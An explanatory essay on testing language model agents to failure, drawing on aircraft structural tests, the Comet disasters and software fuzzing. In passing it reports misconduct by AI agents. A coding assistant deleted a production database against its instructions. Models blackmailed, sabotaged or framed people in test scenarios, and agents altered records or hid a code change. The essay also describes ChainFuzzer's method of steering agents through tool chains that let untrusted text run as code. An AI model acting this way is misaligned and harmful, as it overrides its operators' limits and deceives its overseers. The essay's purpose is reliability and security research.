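# Destructive Testing to Failure for Language Model Agents

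## What a test to failure measures

Destructive testing means loading a specimen until it fails and recording the load and the manner of the failure. Laboratories pull steel bars until they break, car makers drive new models into barriers, and earthquake engineers shake model buildings on a platform and film the collapse. Each test destroys a specimen, so the method suits mass-produced goods far better than one-off structures such as dams. The engineer directly observes the load at which the specimen stops working. Designers then require that load to be some multiple, called the safety factor, of the greatest load they expect in service. Programmers do something similar when they feed a program malformed input until it crashes.

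Testers now do something similar to language model agents. A language model takes in text and puts out text. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it pursue a task over many steps by calling tools. The model selects an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model selects the next action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides this software into a harness, which can include approval checkpoints, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to particular tools and services. An agent can issue refunds, edit code or alter a database, so its failures have effects outside the conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

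### Three aims

A tester who tries to break something may want to find faults, locate a threshold or estimate a failure rate. People confuse the results because one run can serve all three aims.

Most people who break software are looking for faults, and they want as many different failures as possible so that a programmer can remove the causes. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing and count stress testing among its methods. They compare it with operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs from the distribution expected in real operation and waits for failures. Their mathematical models do not show either approach to be better in general. But they found that for some programs, the technique that is best at exposing failures does not deliver the best reliability, because it exposes trivial problems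 that users would hardly ever meet.

Software faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) recounts an old study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. By Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year for users, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

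A structural engineer tests to failure to find the failure threshold, which is the load at which the structure fails. Where chance plays a part, the threshold is the load at which the probability of failure reaches a stated level, such as one half. It is measured in units of load, such as tonnes, cycles or, for an agent, steps of a task. The threshold does not depend on how often that load arises in practice.

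A buyer usually wants to know the agent's failure rate, such as how many of the next thousand tasks from the staff will go wrong. Zhao calls tests that measure this acceptance testing, and they need a justified link between the sample and the intended use. A red team (people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) that breaks an agent in 30 out of 100 attempts has done good fault-finding, but it has not shown that the agent fails 30% of the time, because the team chose attempts that were likely to break it.

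### From breaking loads to a failure rate

The load is the condition that the tester raises, such as the force on a wing or the number of cycles. For an agent, it could be the length of the task, the rate of tool errors or the number of attempts. The failure criterion is the rule the tester sets before the test to decide whether a run counts as a failure. Even for structures, the choice of criterion isn't obvious. *Beyond the Factor of Safety* (Schultz, Gouldby and colleagues, 2010), a US Army study mainly about levees, defines "failure" as any shortfall from a designated level of service. It also notes that earthquake assessors sort buildings into four damage states, from fully serviceable to collapsed.

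How a tester defines failure can reverse the verdict on an agent's run. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the final answer is right, and would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the matter to a human. A tester who checks only whether the agent finished the task would score both runs the other way.

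Once the load and the criterion are settled, the results of a test form a fragility curve, F(s), which gives the probability of failure as a function of the load s. Engineers first drew such curves around 1980 to assess the risk that earthquakes pose to nuclear plants. For a brittle, well-understood object, the curve is a step, where F is zero below the critical load and one above it. Where the object's strength is uncertain, the curve is S-shaped. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (2017) interprets F(s) as the cumulative distribution of the greatest load that the structure can bear. If twenty bars are loaded until they break, the share that broke at or below load s is therefore an estimate of F(s).

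The threshold alone leaves out most of the information about how the probability of failure changes with load. Schultz and colleagues use a lognormal curve, F(s) = Φ(ln(s/m)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, m is the threshold, or the load at which the probability of failure is one half, and σ is the spread in strength. For three designs with m = 100, the probability of failure at a load of 50, half the threshold, is almost zero if σ is 0.1, about 8% if σ is 0.5 and about 32% if σ is 1.5.

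The other ingredient is the use distribution, g(s): how often each load occurs in real deployment. Software engineers call it the operational profile, and Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, laid out a systematic way to determine it. The failure rate in use is the fragility curve averaged over the use distribution:

failure rate in use = Σ g(s) × F(s), summed over every load s

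Schultz and colleagues use this sum to combine the probability of each flood level with the probability that the levee fails at that level. Zhao gives the same sum for conventional software, but uses 1 or 0 in place of F(s) because a deterministic program either fails on a given input or does not.

A destructive test measures F but gives no information about g, because the tester, rather than the users, chose the loads. According to *Seismic reliability assessment of classical columns subjected to near-fault ground motions* (2013), fragility analysis arose in the nuclear industry to make this same separation between the structural work and the work of seismologists, who estimated the shaking to expect.

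For agents, the seismologists' half (how often each kind of demand occurs) is mostly missing. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes how a company might supply it by sorting the demands on the agent into kinds, using features that predict difficulty, and counting how many entries in a usage log fall into each. But *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates its profiles by weighting benchmark datasets, and leaves deriving them from real usage to later research. The weights matter a good deal. In that paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were nine-tenths of the easier kind would get correct answers to about 87% of them, and a user with the proportions reversed about 59%.

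### Two agents under tool errors

An invented example shows how much test results can differ from results in deployment. Two agents run the same tasks at four levels of tool errors, which serve as the load.

| Tool errors | Share of use, g | Failure rate of agent A | Failure rate of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Low | 0.080 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| High | 0.019 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
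| Extreme | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A stress test that weights the four levels equally ranks agent B above agent A, with failure rates of 20.5% and 30%, although B fails more often in use. In use, agent A fails in 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.019 × 0.25 + 0.001 × 0.90 of its tasks, or 1.8%, and the same sum for agent B comes to 3.5%. The test therefore overstates A's failure rate by a factor of about seventeen and B's by a factor of about six.

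Extreme errors cause three quarters of agent A's failures in the test but only a twentieth of its failures in use. Half of its failures in use come from runs with no tool errors, where it fails a third as often as agent B. Agent B would be the better choice only for a user who encountered extreme errors more than a twentieth as often as error-free runs, and in the table they occur one nine-hundredth as often.

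The problem is the averaging, not the test data, and a tester who publishes the failure rate at each level lets readers apply their own weights. Zhao points to importance sampling, the formal version of this, in which the tester runs failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then reweights the outcomes by their real frequency. This still requires an estimate of g and many runs at the easy levels, where a tester trying to cause failures will tend to do too few. A hundred runs without tool errors would produce on average one failure from agent A and three from agent B, too few to tell the two apart.

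The formula also requires F(s) to be the same in the laboratory as in the field. This is true only if the load captures every relevant difference between them, and often it does not. Sclar and colleagues, cited by Zhao, changed the format of prompts while keeping their meaning and found that the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old, but in 2026 Rabanser and colleagues still found that models differed substantially in their sensitivity to paraphrased instructions.

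### How agents differ from specimens

A failed run leaves the model unchanged. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the model as a stateless inference engine, with whatever persists between steps held in the scaffold. A tester can therefore put the same agent through the same load a thousand times and count the failures, whereas a laboratory can break a given metal bar only once. Any damage is to the agent's surroundings, such as files and databases, which the tester has to restore before each run. If the agent keeps notes from one task to the next, the tester also has to reset its memory, or the later runs will test a different system.

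Part of a structural fragility curve reflects differences between specimens, since even two bars from one batch have different flaws. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a test of one is a test of all, and a weakness in one is present in every deployment at once. This holds only for copies with exactly the same configuration. Zhao includes the system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing in the system being assessed, and Pan and colleagues call for a retest of the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes.

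An agent's results vary randomly between runs, much as physical test results vary between specimens. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents in business software and restores the environment to an identical state before each run, yet one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than all the differences between configurations, and 42% of the combinations of task and configuration finished in some runs but not in others. Averaging over a whole benchmark reduces this variation but does not remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agents ten times each on a set of programming tasks, and an agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

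Much of this variation comes from sampling, since a model normally draws each word or part of a word at random from a probability distribution. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off wherever a model allowed it, by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. They ran each task five times and still found low consistency across all 15 models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

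This makes the usual procedure for a steel bar unreliable for agents. Suppose a tester takes agent A from the example up the four levels, with one run at each, and stops at the first failure. The recorded breaking point will be "extreme" in 64% of such tests, "high" in 24% and one of the two lower levels in 5%. In the remaining 7%, the agent will not fail. A threshold for an agent must therefore specify a probability of failure, and the tester needs repeated runs at every load to find it.

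Load on an agent has no single unit. The force on a wing can always be measured in newtons, but ten extra steps, a tool error rate of 20% and a badly worded request share no scale, so *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats reliability as a surface over repetition, perturbation and fault level. A tester has to state which load increased and what stayed fixed. Drawing a curve also takes more than one load level. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults only at a rate of 0.2, and most models' performance fell little. The experiment cannot show whether those models would decline gradually at higher rates or collapse just above 0.2.

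Finally, a test may become less useful once a developer has trained away the failure it found. When engineers reinforce a spar where it cracked, it becomes stronger in flight as well as in the test rig, because the force is the same in both. Training a model may improve its behavior only in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at the AI company Anthropic using fictional scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on similar scenarios, with responses that reasoned about ethics, cut misconduct in the test from 22% to about 3%, and more data cut it to about 1%. However, this training did not reduce misconduct on separate, held-out audits.

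Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from the training data it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A near-zero score on the old test therefore no longer distinguished a well-behaved model from one that had only been trained on similar scenarios. Some repairs carry over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement on the test from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, and that model also did better on a broader assessment. But after developers had largely dealt with the original blackmail test, a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog described new scenarios in which agents altered records or hid a code change.

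## Aircraft structures loaded until they break

Aircraft engineers use breaking loads to help decide whether a design is safe to fly. They test the structure of a new airliner in two ways. In a static test, hydraulic jacks push on it with increasing force until it reaches a required load or breaks. In a fatigue test, the jacks apply ordinary flight loads many thousands of times, because metal that easily withstands a load once may crack if the load is repeated. Both tests give useful thresholds, but in 1953 a fatigue test badly misled the makers of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner.

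### Bending a wing

The load in a static test is a force, which engineers compare with the limit load, the greatest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor. For large aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets this factor at 1.5 and applies a different failure criterion at each load. Up to the limit load, the structure may bend, but not enough to interfere with safe operation, and it must not be left with harmful permanent deformation. At the ultimate load, permanent deformation is acceptable, but the structure must hold for at least three seconds without failing. SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load* gives the same factor and duration for European rules. The American clause, *Factor of safety*, has not changed since 1970.

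FlightGlobal described how Boeing broke a 787 wing box, the load-bearing core of a wing. Jacks raised the load in 10% steps to 130% of the limit load, then steadily until the box failed. Boeing said the box failed above 150%, in the place its engineers had expected, but did not disclose the exact load. FlightGlobal also reported that Boeing later loaded a complete 787 airframe to 150%, which bent the wings upwards by about 25 feet. Stopping at 150% shows that a wing meets the requirement, but measuring how far it exceeds the requirement takes a test to failure.

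Engineers express the difference as a margin of safety:

margin of safety = failure load / (limit load × safety factor) − 1

If the structure breaks exactly at the ultimate load, the margin is zero. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains that an aircraft has many margins because each applies to one load condition, one location on a part and one mode of failure.

In 1995 Boeing loaded the wings of a 777 until they broke at 154% of the limit load, about 2.7% above the required 150% (Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*). In February 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 ruptured on a test rig in Toulouse. AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006) reports that it broke at 1.45 times the limit load, with the wingtip bent up 24.3 feet, and FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture* gives the same load. That was about 3.3% below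 the required 1.5. Relative to its limit load, the wing that passed was only about 6% stronger than the wing that failed.

The A380 had already carried its limit load, as AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) pointed out, so nobody had reason to think the wing would break in normal service. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* quotes Airbus's head of engineering, Alain Garcia, as saying that calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load" because the company had tried to save weight.

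Airbus strengthened the wing but did not break another one. The journalist Max Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus began installing an interim strengthening package on the production line while engineers worked on a permanent redesign. A magazine article reproduced in a forum thread, *A380 modification because of the test results*, says the package consisted of strips bolted along the stringers, the long stiffeners inside the wing skin, and added 30 kg to wings already built. Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, told FlightGlobal that the static test "will not be redone" because the company had enough evidence that the wing was good. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, recounts that the regulators accepted this and the A380 entered service without a second destructive test.

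The margin of safety is based on a threshold from one specimen, and the rules do not require an estimate of how likely another wing is to break at a given load. A factor of 1.5 protects passengers only if wings of the same design differ little in strength. If wing failures follow the lognormal fragility curve that Schultz and colleagues use, and half of all wings would fail at 1.5 times the limit load, then about one wing in 40,000 would fail at the limit load itself when the spread σ is 0.1, and about one in eleven when σ is 0.3. An agent whose results vary widely between runs would need a factor much larger than 1.5 for the same protection.

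Engineers also cannot predict from a static margin whether cracks will develop in service. In 2012 the European regulator ordered inspections of the entire A380 fleet for cracks in the wing-rib feet, which attach the wing's internal ribs to its skin. Airbus estimated the cost of the modifications at €260 million, according to AIN's *EASA Requires A380 Structural Inspection for Cracking* (2013).

### Counting cycles until a crack

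To measure fatigue, a laboratory cycles small samples of metal, called coupons, at a fixed stress and counts the cycles until each one breaks. It repeats this at other stresses and plots the stress, S, against the number of cycles to failure, N. The result is the S-N curve, which dates from August Wöhler's work on railway axles in the nineteenth century. Over much of its range, the curve follows a power law that O. H. Basquin introduced in 1910:

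N = C / S^k

C and k are constants that depend on the material. If k is 5, for example, raising the stress by 20% shortens the life by a factor of 2.5, and doubling the stress shortens it by a factor of 32. A modest error in the estimated stress therefore produces a large error in the estimated life.

Steel and titanium alloys have a fatigue limit, a stress below which they seem to endure any number of cycles, although some researchers doubt that any metal has a true limit. A designer working in steel can try to keep every stress below the fatigue limit. Aluminium has none, and even a small stress will eventually break it if repeated enough times, so designers of aluminium airframes have to work with a limit on the number of flights instead.

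That number varies even between specimens made from the same drawings. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) put the variation at 9 to 1 or more when the stress is high. Small differences in the thickness of the metal, or around rivets and bolts, are enough to cause it. The report also noted that a single test cannot show whether its specimen was weak or strong. Engineers in Australia tested 110 sets of wings from Mustang fighters to measure the variation, but nobody can afford to test airliners in such numbers.

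Manufacturers instead test a single airframe for several times its expected life, which leaves some margin for copies weaker than the one tested. Boeing (1997) reported that a 777 had completed 120,000 simulated flights, equal to 60 years of service. The test ran about 250 flights a day. Boeing has set the same target for its new 777-9, and *Bending the 777-9* (2026) describes this as more than three lifetimes. By July 2026 the rig had simulated more than 63,000 flights.

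Each simulated flight runs from taxiing out to taxiing in, and engineers grade the flights from A to E. Most are E flights, which are short and in mild weather. A flights are the harshest, with events such as thunderstorms over mountain passes. The mixture reflects how likely the aircraft is to meet each condition, so the test includes an estimate of the use distribution, which a static test to ultimate load does not.

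What counts as failure in a fatigue test depends on the design philosophy. In a safe-life design, a crack ends a part's useful life. Engineers assign the part a number of cycles, and operators repair or replace it when it reaches that number, whether or not it has cracked. In a damage-tolerant design, engineers assume that cracks will occur and make sure the structure can still fly safely until an inspection finds them, so failure means a crack that becomes dangerous between two inspections. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes modern damage-tolerant standards as a combination of safe-life and the older fail-safe approach, in which other parts can take over the load from a broken one.

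Damage-tolerance rules still rely on full-scale tests. EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires a manufacturer to state the number of flights or hours for which these tests have shown that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. The manufacturer may receive its certificate before the test ends if it has shown at least a year of safe operation.

Regulators can use inspection results to correct a threshold that was too optimistic. EASA first required operators to check part of the A380's rear wing spars 15 years after the wing box was assembled. As results came in, it brought the check forward to 12.5 years and then to 11.5 (EASA, 2024). A safe-life limit lacks this protection because operators may not look for cracks before the part reaches it.

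### The Comet's misleading test

The Comet was a safe-life design with a target of 10,000 flights. At cruising height, its cabin pressure exceeded the outside pressure by about 8.25 pounds per square inch, a difference known as P. British rules required the cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent deformation and 2P without breaking. De Havilland designed it for 2½P and tested it to 2P. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, the company and the Air Registration Board, which certified British airliners, believed that a cabin undamaged by a static test to 2P would not later fail from fatigue under repeated loading at P.

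Engineers raised the pressure in a 26-foot section of the front cabin to between P and 2P about 30 times, and to slightly over P another 2,000 times. In 1953, when regulators were drafting fatigue requirements for pressure cabins, de Havilland fatigue-tested the same section. The skin failed at the corner of a window after about 16,000 more cycles, for a total of 18,000. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the company concluded that the cabin was safe by an ample margin.

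On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline suspended its services, and a committee looked for causes. De Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin, because they thought 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about its fatigue life. Engineers modified many other parts of the aircraft, and flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

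The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then tested a whole Comet in a tank of water. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin bursts gently in it. With air, the burst would have been as powerful as a 500-pound bomb and would have destroyed the evidence of where it began. The aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service, and its cabin failed at a window corner after another 1,830 simulated flights in the tank. A senior engineer at the laboratory estimated that the total of 3,060 equalled about 2,500 real flights, since the tank did not reproduce engine vibration and some other causes of fatigue.

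| Cabin | Highest pressure before the fatigue test or accident | Pressure cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2P | 18,000 |
| Aircraft in the water tank | 1⅓P | 3,060 |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | 1⅓P | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 1⅓P | 900 |

Salvage crews recovered very little of the aircraft lost near Naples, so the evidence that it failed in the same way is indirect. If it did, the longest-lasting of the three complete aircraft lasted a little over 3 times as long as the shortest-lasting, which is well within normal scatter. But the test section lasted 6 times as long as the aircraft in the tank and 20 times as long as the Naples aircraft.

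The inquiry's main explanation was that the earlier overpressure had strengthened the section. Stress concentrates at the corners of an opening. De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of skin near the window corners. Measurements on the aircraft in the tank suggested about 43,000 at the edge itself, at normal cabin pressure. At 2P the stress there should have doubled to 86,000, above the roughly 65,000 at which the alloy breaks, yet the test section had survived.

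The test cabin survived because aluminium is ductile. At high pressure, the metal at the corner stretched permanently instead of breaking. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal sprang back to its original size and squeezed the stretched part. The next time the cabin reached P, the stress at the corner, where a fatigue crack would otherwise have started, was much lower than in a new cabin. Production Comets had never gone to 2P, so they did not have this protection.

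The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report calls this at least a partial explanation and accepts that it could not be proved directly. The test section also had fewer windows than a real cabin, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end near the critical windows, which would have changed the stresses around them. The FAA is more definite and attributes the long life "in large part" to the change in the metal. Both accounts agree that the test section no longer represented the aircraft in service.

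De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the overpressure might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought it made no difference because the result far exceeded the number of flights any Comet had made. The inquiry considered this reasonable given what engineers then knew. However, the bias was much larger than the apparent margin. The test implied a life 1.8 times the target, but complete aircraft failed after 9% to 31% of the target.

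The overpressure gave a cautious test of static strength, as engineers usually expect of a harsh test, but it made the results of the later fatigue test too optimistic. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". The Air Registration Board also decided to ask for at least two airframes of each prototype, one for static tests and one for fatigue.

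Training an agent on the failures from one test and then measuring it on similar scenarios, as Kutasov and colleagues did, can bias the result in much the same way.

### Why a breaking load can say something about service

An ultimate load is useful only if the limit load is right. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires manufacturers to check their load predictions against in-flight measurements, unless they show that their methods are reliable. By the early 1950s, engineers could determine how often aircraft met gusts of each strength. Agent developers mostly lack comparable records of the conditions their agents meet in service. Without them, a tester can raise the rate of tool errors until an agent fails, but cannot tell whether that rate is 1.5 times the worst rate in service or a tenth of it.

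Engineers also know a lot about how structures break. The 787's wing box failed where Boeing had predicted, which supported calculations that also apply to loads and places the test did not cover. Airbus could use analysis to justify its reinforced wing without breaking another one. The Comet's designers knew about fatigue, and Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* lists the belief that it was unknown at the time as a myth. But they had not measured the stress at the edge of the windows, so they could not tell that 18,000 cycles was implausibly high. Agent testing has no established equivalent of the S-N curve to expose an implausible result or predict the failure rate at an untested load.

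Finally, the specimen has to match the product. Boeing takes its test airframes from the production line. The 777 used for static tests was the second off the line, according to Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*, and the 777-9 in the fatigue rig was the fourth. Copies of a model are identical, so a tested agent can match the deployed one exactly, but only if it has the same tools, instructions and memory.

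## Fuzzing: from crashing programs to breaking agents

An engineer can break a wing by increasing the load on it. Software testers have no equivalent load to increase, because an input that crashes a program may be no longer or more complicated than one it handles well. Instead, they run the program on huge numbers of varied inputs and see which ones make it fail, a method called fuzzing. Testing harder means trying more inputs, and the result is usually a list of failures instead of a threshold.

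### Random characters

Fuzzing began with a bad telephone line. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe how one of them was working from home on a stormy night when noise on the line added stray characters to his commands. He was surprised that these characters crashed basic UNIX programs.

The three then wrote a program called fuzz, which produces a stream of random characters. They fed its output to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of UNIX. The streams were 1,000 to 100,000 characters long, and some included non-printing characters. On the six versions they tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung.

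The failure criterion was easy to check because a UNIX program that crashes leaves behind a "core" file, and a script could look for one after each run. A basic utility should not crash on any text, so a crash was nearly always a real fault. But Miller and colleagues did not check whether the output was correct, so a sorting program that put its lines in the wrong order would have passed.

Their percentages are also shares of programs, not of runs, so a utility counted as faulty if any random stream crashed it, even if its users would never type anything similar. Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) repeated the study in *Fuzz Revisited* and found that every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, though failure rates were still significant. They also simulated a memory shortage, which crashed almost half of the programs they tested that way.

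### The coverage-guided loop

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects structured input, such as an image file, because the program rejects them at the first check. Most modern fuzzers get further by using feedback from each run. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, divide the process into five phases:

1. The tester adds code to the program that records which parts of it run.
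2. The tester collects seeds, which are valid example inputs such as small image files.
3. The fuzzer picks a seed, favouring those most likely to lead somewhere new.
4. It mutates the seed, for example by changing a few bytes at random.
5. It runs the program on the mutant and checks for a crash. If the mutant reached new behaviour, such as a branch of the code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and returns to step 3.

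A coverage-guided fuzzer can get past a program's checks one at a time, because an input that passes the first check becomes a seed, and some mutation of it may pass the second. Yu and colleagues note that fuzzers still get stuck where an input has to satisfy several conditions at once or follow a protocol.

Testers have also found ways to make more faults cause a crash. AddressSanitizer, for example, inserts checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory, even if it would otherwise have kept running. Because crashes are easy to detect, fuzzing can run on a very large scale. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reported that Google was generating about 10 trillion test inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects.

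### Estimating what a campaign missed

A fuzzer may run for a week without causing a single crash. Böhme borrowed a method from ecology to work out how much reassurance this should give. Ecologists who have caught a sample of insects in a rainforest can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they have not yet seen. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species. The estimate is:

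probability that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far, and f₁ is the number of singletons, meaning behaviours that exactly one input has produced. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts how Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented this estimate, f₁/n, now called the Good-Turing estimate, while breaking German naval codes. If 10,000 inputs have produced 12 behaviours that occurred only once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.0012, so the tester should expect a new behaviour about once every 830 inputs.

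Suppose the tester removes one of the 10,000 inputs at random. The chance that none of the other 9,999 produced the same behaviour is 0.0012, because only 12 inputs produced a singleton. The next input is in almost the same position as the removed one, so its chance of producing a new behaviour is also about 0.0012.

If each crash counts as a separate behaviour, undiscovered crashes are among the undiscovered behaviours. The estimate is then an upper bound on the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals a fault the campaign has missed. Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on an image-decoding library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs there were 447 singletons, so the bound was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs there were 95, and the bound fell to about 0.8 in a million. After a week, AFL had found no crashes and an estimated 99.7% of the paths it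 could reach.

The bound covers only inputs that the same fuzzer could generate from the same seeds. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets it in security as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better fuzzer finds something the assessor missed. The bound does not apply to ordinary use, because users send different inputs. If the 10,000 inputs were a random sample from a usage log, 0.0012 would apply to ordinary use. The same is true for an agent if the tester can sort its runs into distinct behaviours.

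The estimate also assumes that every input is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Coverage-guided fuzzers deliberately break this assumption by further mutating any mutant that reaches new code, which makes similar behaviours more likely. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and point out that the probability of discovering a particular error rises during the campaign. An estimate that includes inputs from before the fuzzer reached new code can therefore understate the remaining risk.

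In one example from Böhme's earlier experiment, AFL had run 70.5% of the image library's statements after ten minutes, and a related statistical method predicted that this would rise to 71.7% by fifteen minutes. It actually rose to 83.3%. His predictions from one hour onwards were all within a percentage point, so the problem was worst early, when the fuzzer was still making large discoveries. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that adaptive bias also prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach.

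The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high, because testers often count singletons among small pieces of code that depend on each other. If one input is the first to enter a function with fifty blocks of code, it adds fifty singletons but is only one discovery. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that this can considerably overstate the risk, which leads testers to keep fuzzing a program when there is little left to find.

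### Agents that fail without crashing

An agent that refunds the wrong customer finishes its run without crashing. The tester needs another way to recognise the failure, such as a rule about what the agent's tools did or a judge model (a language model that grades the result). Both can make errors, which affect any count of failures.

Even the ordinary software around the model can fail without crashing. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three frameworks for building agents. The frameworks are written in Python, where faults rarely crash the whole process. Some faults raise the same error message a user gets for calling the software incorrectly, while others raise no error and return a wrong result. For example, LlamaIndex should have kept one copy when the same fact was stored twice, but a faulty comparison made it save the duplicate without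 warning.

LogicHunter uses a language model to write tests from the frameworks' source code, documentation and examples of real use. Each test includes a statement of what should be true afterwards, such as "only one copy exists". When a test fails, a judge agent reads the documentation and source code and runs its own experiments. The tool reports a bug only if four separate judge sessions all agree.

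Long and colleagues found 40 previously unknown bugs, 32 of which were silent. The frameworks' developers had confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Four existing testing tools reported none, partly because two were designed to look for hard crashes and the other two to write tests that cover code and catch later changes in its behaviour. For a fairer comparison, the same judge agent and human checkers reviewed the 506 most promising failures that the four tools had produced, and found only one real bug.

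The study also shows that a raw count of failures can be badly misleading. Two developers labeled each of 1,000 sampled test failures, and only 28 were real bugs, so counting every failure would have overstated the number of bugs by a factor of 36. A judge model that saw only the test and its error message found about 17 of the real bugs, but it also wrongly flagged some 41 of the other 972 failures, or about 4%. As a result, only 29% of its reports were correct. A judge with the same false positive rate would report a failure rate of about 4% for an agent that never failed.

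LogicHunter's judge was right in 91% of its reports and found 72% of the real bugs, about 20 of the 28. On a separate set of 31 bugs that developers had fixed, it found only 61%, fewer than the simpler judges did, because it requires more evidence before reporting a bug. This suits a team that wants few false alarms, but anyone using such a judge to measure a failure rate would have to correct for the failures it misses.

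When a tool causes the harm, a tester can check what the tool did. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, looked for security flaws that arise when an agent passes data from one tool to the next. They studied 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools in total. An agent asked to fix a bug might search the web, download a file, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable, but together they allow a stranger's text to run as code.

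ChainFuzzer starts from the tools that could do serious harm, such as those that run code or query a database, and works backwards through the source code to find chains of tools that could supply them with data. For each chain, a language model writes a request meant to lead the agent through it. If the agent doesn't follow the chain, the model revises the request until the agent completes the whole chain five times in a row. Wu and colleagues counted a vulnerability only when they observed untrusted data reaching the dangerous operation.

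The researchers confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of them (82.74%) needed several tools. On average, the first one in each agent took about 19 minutes to find. The researchers also tested versions of ChainFuzzer that lacked one component. It found 63 vulnerabilities without the search for chains and 96 without the revised requests, so both components matter to this design. They did not compare ChainFuzzer with rival tools, which might have found many of the same flaws.

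Because of the revisions, the results also don't measure how often agents would fail in real use. The first version of a request led the agent along the intended chain in 27% of runs, and the revised version did so in 95%. This is useful to a security tester, because a flaw that can be reproduced reliably is much easier to fix. But how often real users would lead an agent into the same chain depends on their own requests, which the tester has replaced with wording chosen to trigger it.

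Sometimes a tester can recognise a failure by comparing two runs. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that keep a memory between conversations. Even when every stored fact is correct, an agent may use the wrong one. A rephrased question may bring up a different record, or an old record may rank above the one that replaced it.

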